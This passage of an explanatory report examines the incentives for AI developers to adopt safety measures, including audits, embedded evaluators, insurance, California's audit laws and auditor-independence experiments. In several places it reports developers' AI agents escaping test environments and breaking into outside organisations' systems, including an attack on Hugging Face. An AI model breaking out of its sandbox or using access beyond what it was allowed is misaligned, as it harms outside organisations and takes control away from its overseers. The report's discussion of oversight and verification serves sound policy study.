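### Who gains from the rules

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. An opinion piece on the blog AI Central makes this charge about the proposals that followed the Hugging Face breach. Audits and embedded evaluators require lawyers and compliance staff, which the largest developers can easily afford. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central organisation for an evaluator to join. The piece also argues that the proposals ignore the engineering failures behind the breach, such as the weak isolation of OpenAI's test systems.

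Supporters can reply that the rules exempt small companies. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A start-up or a group of volunteers would fall below the thresholds in both proposals. Some of the largest publishers of open-weight models, such as Meta, also have an organisation that an evaluator could join.

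The exemption doesn't help a company that has just outgrown it. If compliance costs every covered developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 2% of its revenue, and one with $20 billion pays 0.05%. Legislators could reduce the difference by phasing in the duties or charging fees in proportion to revenue. The complaint about engineering is partly right too. An outside evaluator could inspect how a developer isolates its tests, but only if the rules or the contract make this part of the evaluator's job.

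Large developers' lobbying does not clearly support the charge that mandatory rules mainly protect the leading companies. OpenAI opposed four California AI bills until September 2026, when it dropped its opposition and called for mandatory national rules on the same day. If the charge were right, it should have welcomed such rules earlier. But a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to prefer a single federal law that it helped to write to a different law in each state. OpenAI's support would be more convincing if it also backed provisions that would cost it more than its rivals, such as fines that rise with turnover.

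## Reputation, staff and investors

Social incentives, meaning approval and disapproval, can change what a company does even when the law doesn't require it to act. They can come from the public, employees, investors and rival developers. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same thing that day, although no law required OpenAI to respond.

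Approval rewards safety only if people can tell a safe company from an unsafe one. Suppose customers would pay $4 a month more for a safe chatbot, and they know that one of two developers is safe but not which. They will pay about $2 more for either chatbot. The unsafe developer collects the extra $2 without paying for any safety measures, and the safe one would still collect it if it secretly dropped its own. The measures therefore add nothing to *R* in the inequality.

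### What customers will pay for

Much of the evidence about customers consists of what people say they would do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a 2026 survey, asked people what they would pay for AI agents. The median answer was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for health or personal finance, and $2 for emotional support.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for it. Each additional unit of trust was associated with 1.52 times the odds of paying, which is about the difference between a 50% and a 60% chance. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant association with the amount. If trust causes people to pay, a reputation for safety would bring a developer more customers rather than a higher price. The survey can't establish causation, since people who like AI may both trust it and want to buy it. It also measured trust in AI generally,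 not trust in one developer over another.

Experiments can get closer to real behaviour by making people spend money. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a method in which each participant bids for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that pays $0.50 for success. The researchers then draw a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much pays that price and does the task. Someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time does best by bidding $0.30, which is what the chance is worth to her. If she bid $0.20, she would miss the chance to buy at $0.25, and if she bid $0.40, she might have to pay $0.35.

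In another experiment, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. People who used the personalised service bid more on average than the label was worth in economic terms, although in theory they should have bid less than people who avoided the service. This is encouraging for developers that invest in data security. The researchers caution that their label removed all doubt, which many real labels can't do. A data leak also hurts the person buying the label, so we can't infer from this result whether she would pay to protect a stranger's website.

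Observed behaviour is harder to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. Its revenue for July to September was still 47% higher than in the previous quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was slow growth for Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mostly blames on customers' dislike of several of its models and on a strong competitor. So customers did not leave en masse, but nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the breaches.

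### Pressure from employees

Employees can often see whether a safety measure is in use, which customers usually can't. Researchers can resign and take their knowledge with them, perhaps to a rival. Employees can also sign an open letter, which spreads the risk of speaking out among everyone who signs, or become whistleblowers and give outsiders information the company has kept to itself. Applicants can turn down jobs, which makes hiring slower and more expensive.

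In the first worked example, a company turned down a $30 million measure that would have saved it only $10 million a year. If it expected 15 researchers to leave over that decision, and replacing each would cost $2 million, *R* would rise by $30 million and the company would adopt the measure. These numbers are also invented. The threat of leaving works best where researchers are scarce and their employer believes they would go.

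Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns went mainstream after the resignation. Within days, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. The timing makes it plausible that Coxon influenced him, but Amodei gave two reasons unrelated to the resignation. AI was advancing drastically fast, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

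Employees can lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were "afraid to speak". Whoever is right, employees who aren't sure which conversations with outsiders the rules allow have a good reason to avoid all of them.

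### Employees who own shares

Employees who own shares in a developer lose money if a pause lowers its value. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon left before his equity vested, meaning he had not yet fully earned his shares. His warning was more believable because he gave up money to make it. Colleagues who shared his worries might have stayed to avoid the same loss.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, with some exceptions. A hypothetical employee with 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, could therefore sell 10,000 immediately. If Anthropic then announced a long pause and the price fell 20% from the offer price, she would lose about $1.5 million on her other 90,000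 shares. An engineer who makes models more capable might also worry about having no work during a pause, unless the company had already planned safety work for him.

Shares can also encourage caution. An employee would lose the value of her remaining shares if a disaster destroyed the company, and once she has sold enough to live on, she can afford to resign. It's hard to say whether shares do more to encourage caution or to discourage it. But a pause would probably lower the share price soon and visibly, while shareholders would never see the losses from a disaster it prevented.

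Anthropic has partly separated its employees' votes from their wealth. It gives them Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits. Zvi explains that an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares she has pledged to charity. If the share price falls, she loses no money on the pledged shares, though her charity gets less.

### A race to the top?

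Anthropic has long argued that developers can put useful pressure on each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which safety becomes "something on which AI companies compete". If one developer adopts a good safety measure, its rivals look careless until they do the same.

His pledge to give an outside team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's is a good test of this idea. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman replied that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a good idea and that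 OpenAI would do it too.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

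In October, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that came closer to the original promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out its terms. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms at length, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

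| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced 15 October | Signed 16 November |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
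| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Talking to staff | Office space inside the company | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Zvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators get access chosen for each assessment instead of the general access an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator.

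OpenAI and Anthropic each had reasons to invite evaluators regardless of what the other did. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. But the break-ins don't explain why he endorsed Anthropic's particular arrangement on the day Amodei proposed it. Peer pressure explains that better, and it seems to have been strong enough to get OpenAI to make a promise and keep part of it. In a true race to the top, one would expect OpenAI to match or improve on the terms METR had already obtained at Anthropic.

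The pledge might also be a weak signal, one that a careless company could give as easily as a careful one. Hosting six visitors takes little effort at a company with about 5,300 employees. The greater burden is the risk that they will publish something damaging, which is higher for a company with more to hide, so METR's right to publish without approval is informative. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, has less access and needs the company's approval to publish, so outsiders can infer less from its involvement.

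Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, which suggests that it gave something up in the final terms with METR, although none of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a release. Anthropic has been more guarded about slowing down, which would be a much larger sacrifice. Zvi interprets its stock market filing to mean that it will admit evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too.

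### What investors reward

Investors have a reason to care about safety if an accident could destroy the value of their shares. There is little direct evidence of how share prices respond to AI accidents, partly because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded when its agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's share sale offers a rough substitute. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). These warnings and the summer's breaches didn't stop investors from buying, although investors might have paid more otherwise.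 Like a judgment-proof company, shareholders would escape most of the cost of a catastrophe, so the share price would reflect little of it.

Selling shares to the public obliges a company to disclose more, which could help investors tell careful developers from careless ones, but so far it has helped only a little. The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relays Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus, says that Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. The company had separately published a figure for one sample week in July, when 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. An investor would need the same figure from OpenAI, measured in the same way, to compare the two companies. Investors could ask for it during the share sale that OpenAI is preparing.

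Going public may also strengthen the pressure to grow. The draft said that new models drive usage and revenue, so Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and that many of its largest clients could cut their spending or leave.

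The company has also promised to spend heavily on computing power. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, another Reuters report, put the total in the draft at $518 billion or more over a decade. About 80% of this either can't be canceled or must be paid whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. By November, the total had reached about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion was due within 12 months.

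Fixed payments make a delay more expensive because the company can't cut them while it waits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding back a model for six months loses a developer $10 billion in sales. If the developer could cut its computing bill by $6 billion, the delay would cost $4 billion. If it must pay for the computing power anyway, the delay costs the full $10 billion. However, the idle computers could run safety research at almost no extra cost.

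Anthropic could still afford a pause of several months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more in November, which together would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over. The later payments are a bigger problem because they total about $826 billion, or 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company needs to grow quickly to meet them, so it might not be able to afford a lasting slowdown.

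Anthropic's public shareholders can't block a pause simply by voting against it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. These arrangements allow the founders to put safety before profit, but don't require them to pause.

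On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who disliked a pause could still sell their shares, which would lower the price. The founders could ignore this for a while, but it would reduce the savings of the employees they needed to keep.

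## Proving that a measure is in use

Customers, courts, insurers and governments can reward a safety measure only if they can tell that a company uses it. In the first worked example, a measure cost $30 million a year and saved the company $10 million. Suppose customers and insurers would now pay $40 million a year more to a company that uses it. A company that uses the measure ends up $20 million ahead, and one that falsely claims to use it ends up $40 million ahead if nobody finds out. If checks expose half of all false claims, and an exposed company loses the reward, a false claim is worth $20 million on average, the same as complying. If checks expose fewer than half, a false claim is more profitable than complying.

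Penalties also depend on knowing whether a measure is in use, because a regulator can't fine a company for turning off a filter unless it can tell that the filter is off. Some measures can't be observed from outside the company. ChatGPT users, for example, couldn't have noticed that OpenAI was giving its safety team far less than the 20% of computing power it had promised.

### Disclosure, evaluation, audit and certification

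Companies offer four main kinds of evidence that a measure is in use. People often use the terms for them interchangeably, but they differ in who does the checking, what they check, and which standard they check it against.

| | Who looks | At what | Against which standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company itself | Whatever it chooses, or the law obliges it, to report | Often none |
| Evaluation | The company or an outsider | How a model behaves in tests | Often none; the result is a measurement |
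| Audit | An outsider with access to confidential information | The company's claims, systems and practices | Its own policies, the law or good industry practice |
| Certification | A body that others recognise | Evidence from tests and audits | A fixed standard, which the company passes or fails |

Anthropic's published description of its weapons filter, for example, is disclosure. If outside researchers send the model 1,000 dangerous questions and count how many it answers, they are running an evaluation, which measures how the filter performed that day. An auditor could read a year of logs and learn, to take a hypothetical case, that the company had switched the filter off for one large customer in March. A certifier might declare that the filter meets a standard, such as blocking 99% of an agreed set of questions. A small deployer could use the certificate without understanding the evidence,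 but it would learn nothing about dangers the standard left out.

Disclosure is the cheapest of the four methods. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers report dangerous abilities, safeguards, accidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and each other. Commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its next model, would go only to governments. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part. But it could still contribute very little unless someone checked for omissions.

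A law can compel disclosure, but only of what it defines as reportable. California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for which incidents developers must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that in September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts whether to widen the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

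### Promises that nobody enforces

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this.

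A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but told nobody would also score zero. The study therefore can't distinguish broken promises from unproven ones, and neither can an insurer or customer. This is why the researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a way that others can verify.

Outsiders' access had not improved much by January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers that gave deeper access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The terms of the embedded-evaluator agreements of autumn 2026 are more public, but the agreements cover only two developers.

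Safety ratings are meant to make such evidence easier to compare. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about advanced AI, collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then gives each company a letter grade. In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek got Ds, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from AI systems it could no longer control.

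Ratings can add some social pressure, because a poor grade is embarrassing and easy for the Institute to award. But a company can improve its grade by publishing more, even if it doesn't change what it does. The December grades also came out months before the agents of the two highest-rated companies broke into other organisations' systems. Readers of published safety policies had little chance of learning how well either company isolated its tests.

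The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and worker safety. In its early years, the programme had no outside checks and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

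*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that US plants must report to the government. It found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in the same line of business. Companies with worse records were also more likely to join, as one would expect if membership improved a company's image without obliging it to do much.

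This finding shows that a programme with sincere supporters and detailed codes can fail to improve its members' performance noticeably. It doesn't prove that joining made companies careless, because they chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. King and Lenox could detect the failure only because the law made every large plant report its emissions in the same way, whether or not it belonged to the programme. No comparable data exist for AI developers, so a similar failure in an AI programme could go unnoticed for longer.

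### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But neither law requires AI companies to be audited.

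Her law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out these audits. Under the main independence rules, as listed by Mondaq, an auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. Its report must describe the audit's limits and how the company should correct any faults. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

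The rules are weaker for auditors who hope to join the company they audit. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit, but according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. Auditors who hope to work for a developer later therefore still have a reason to please it during the audit.

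SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier. The state can recognise an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. If somebody later sues a company over harm from its model, the company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

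Earlier versions of the bill offered companies much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the bill as then giving civil immunity for harms from certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists a version with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

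To see how much the wording matters, suppose that a developer has a 10% yearly chance of facing a $50 million suit, and that an audit costs $1 million a year. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Legal effect of an audit | Chance of losing the suit | Expected damages per year | Saving from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $2.5 million | – |
| Relevant evidence | 40% | $2 million | $500,000 |
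| Presumption of reasonable care | 20% | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | $2.5 million |

On these numbers, the developer would pay for an audit under either of the stronger rules, but not under the rule that California adopted. The stronger rules would also do more damage if auditors were lenient. A certificate that brings immunity is worth $2.5 million a year to this developer even if the model is dangerous, and a victim could not show a court that the auditor missed something. California's rule lets a judge or jury consider how good the audit was.

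An audit report, like a company's own safety records, could help a victim prove negligence if it identified a fault that the company never fixed. An unsafe company might therefore prefer not to be audited.

Lawmakers' amendments of 24 August also removed the bill's provisions for the state to write a minimum standard and a stricter one for advanced safety. BSA, a lobby group for software companies, welcomed the amendments but still thought it premature for one state to create its own system of verifiers. Without a state standard, two recognised verifiers can check the same developer against different criteria.

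Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought some deadlines forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the new dates.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for recognising IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
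| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The order also asked for advice by 16 November on going further. A panel of four experts advised on the recommendations, which Newsom released two days after the deadline. Under these recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment. This would restore the state standards that lawmakers removed in August and end the voluntary approach.

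One panel member was Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who developed the idea of licensed private regulators for AI. Her expertise is relevant, but she almost certainly already had a view on the question.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes some of the other proposals. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors would fund a public computing service. With compulsory audits, the surcharge would not stop developers from being audited, but it would widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a superficial one.

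These are proposals to legislators, who return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention audits in the part of his statement that CalMatters quotes.

### Voluntary or compulsory

Under a law passed in spring 2026, Connecticut has a multiyear pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. A pilot with five verifiers is easier to supervise than an open market, and the state can end it if the certificates turn out to mean little. Illinois, by contrast, requires outside audits of the developers its law covers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

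Voluntary audits can work if outsiders treat an unaudited company with suspicion. Suppose the safest of ten developers gets an audit. Customers then think less of the other nine, so the safest of those has a reason to get one too, and so on down the list. The process stops if companies have innocent reasons to skip the audit, such as its price, because customers can no longer tell a dangerous developer from one that is saving money. It also depends on customers caring about the harm, and they often don't when it affects strangers.

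Compulsory audits cover careless developers that would never volunteer to be audited. But those developers will look for the least demanding auditor, so auditor quality matters even more when audits are compulsory.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that the main flaw in the Californian, Connecticut and federal schemes is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. For example, a verifier that earned $2 million a year from a developer might lose that income to a more lenient competitor if it refused a certificate. If it certified a dangerous model, it would keep the fee, and any accident would harm other people.

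Supporters of private verification also make a serious argument that verifiers understand the technology better than most officials do, and that competition should push them to keep their methods up to date. This is plausible if verifiers compete on accuracy, but when developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers may compete on how rarely they cause trouble for them.

Auditors can come under pressure from their need for access as well as from payment. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. Paying auditors from public funds would not remove this pressure if developers could still decide which auditors to admit.

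The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a dangerous developer has to pay claims with its own money, so it has a stronger reason than a verifier, which risks only its reputation, to look carefully before it offers cover. But the largest developers can't buy nearly enough cover. Insurers also face a milder form of the same conflict of interest, because one that checks closely can lose customers to a less demanding competitor.

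### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They made four changes to the audits at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

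1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over the money.
3. A second team visited some plants unannounced soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the second team's.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit when their true emissions were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants). The cuts came mostly from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to penalize once it received accurate readings.

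The researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, so the difference between them is good evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them all together. A government that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get much less than an 80% reduction in false reports.

Parts of the package would transfer fairly easily to AI. Under the California recommendations, the state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. This works only if the state has several competent auditors to choose from, and few organisations can currently test the most advanced models.

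Repeating the measurements is harder, because some of them depend on an auditor's judgment. A second team can put the same probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number, or send 1,000 dangerous questions to a weapons filter and compare the results with the first team's. But two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer's board takes safety seriously, and there would be no clear way to decide which of them should get the bonus.

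### Why bounties can destroy an audit market

A government might instead pay auditors a bounty for each violation they catch, so that it pays only for results. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) finds, in a mathematical model, that such bounties can leave a country with no competent auditors.

Each auditor in the model first decides whether to invest in good methods. AI companies see the auditor's choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. The government can't tell the two apart directly. With the model's units converted into dollars, careful auditing loses $1 million after fees, careless auditing breaks even, and the government offers $1.2 million for each audited company.

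Bova compares the bounty with "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it learns that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows the auditor's profit in millions of dollars.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful / careless auditor | Vigilant incentive: careful / careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
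| Always safe | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

The most important case is the bottom row, where companies behave well whenever a competent auditor is watching. The auditor never catches a violation, so the government pays it nothing for the $1 million it spent on deterrence. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe. Raising the bounty to $10 million doesn't help, because there are still no violations to collect it on. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful auditor earns $200,000 in this row and the careless one has to return its payment.

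In Bova's simulations, bounties barely affect safety, while vigilant incentives lead many auditors to invest. Combining the two works less well than vigilant incentives alone. When every company is behaving well, auditors grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour then returns for a time. Where the danger is low, good auditors can also slow companies down for little benefit.

Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out what auditors missed, and in the model it always does. If it discovered only one missed violation in five, a careless auditor would usually keep its payment, and the government would have to offer more than $5 million instead of $1 million to make careful work more profitable than careless work. Waiting for an accident to reveal missed violations would be useless for a danger that might cause one catastrophe in 50 years. The government would need to repeat some audits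 itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or at least receive prompt reports of near misses.

The model also has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and Bova finds that the benefits shrink when only about ten companies matter, which is closer to the situation at the frontier. But the warning about bounties doesn't depend on those numbers. It holds whenever companies can recognise a good auditor and adjust their behaviour, and a developer that lets an auditor into its offices can judge the auditor's quality fairly well.

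### What an auditor would need to see

Even a well-paid and independent auditor needs access to the evidence behind a claim to verify it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information." Many of the contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of it.

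Under one proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, not just the models it sells. Auditors who reviewed only released products would have had no reason to look at the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Depending on the audit's purpose, auditors might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. The computing records would have let an auditor check OpenAI's 20% promise.

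Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an audit's conclusions can be trusted. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives the auditor more confidential information and a view of the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Audits today therefore offer good protection against a developer's mistakes and exaggerations but less against determined deception.

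Audits also go out of date quickly. A yearly audit in January would not catch a company switching off a filter in March. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional thorough reviews with automatic monitoring and a new review after any major release or serious incident. These additional checks are particularly important once a measure becomes costly, because the company may be tempted to drop it long after an audit.

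Developers have legitimate concerns about secrecy. A thief could use an auditor's laptop as another way to reach a model worth billions of dollars, and a former auditor could take trade secrets to a competitor. As a partial solution, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's office under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. Deployers and customers would then have to trust that summary, so the auditor's independence would matter more.

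To protect that independence, Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that supervises the accountants of public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

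Like other compliance costs, the cost of an audit burdens smaller companies most. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to companies whose systems are at most about a year behind the most advanced, and reserve the more demanding level for the leading companies. This would exempt a travel agency with a chatbot but still cover a start-up with an unusually capable model.

Smaller companies may also face demands from customers and insurers even when the law exempts them. A business that sells in several states might need several audits of the same system. To limit this duplication, SB 813 would let companies reuse earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. They would first have to pay someone to identify the gaps between the two sets of requirements, which is cheaper than a second audit but still easier for a company with compliance staff.

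## Designing incentives that companies accept

A developer can refuse a voluntary audit, or agree to one and hide relevant information from the auditor. An incentive scheme must therefore meet two conditions. The participation condition requires that a company be better off joining than staying out. The compliance condition requires that a company that has joined be better off using the safety measure than pretending to.

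Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, probably met only the participation condition. Joining could improve a company's image, but following the codes brought little further benefit.

### Closing the $20 million gap

In the first worked example, a measure cost $30 million a year and saved the company $10 million, which left a gap of $20 million. Suppose a law now requires the measure. Inspectors catch 30% of the companies that only pretend to use it, and each of those pays a $40 million penalty. A company that really uses the measure therefore avoids an average penalty of $12 million. It also gets legal protection and lower insurance premiums worth $9 million. Together with the original $10 million in savings, its total benefit is $31 million, just above the $30 million cost.

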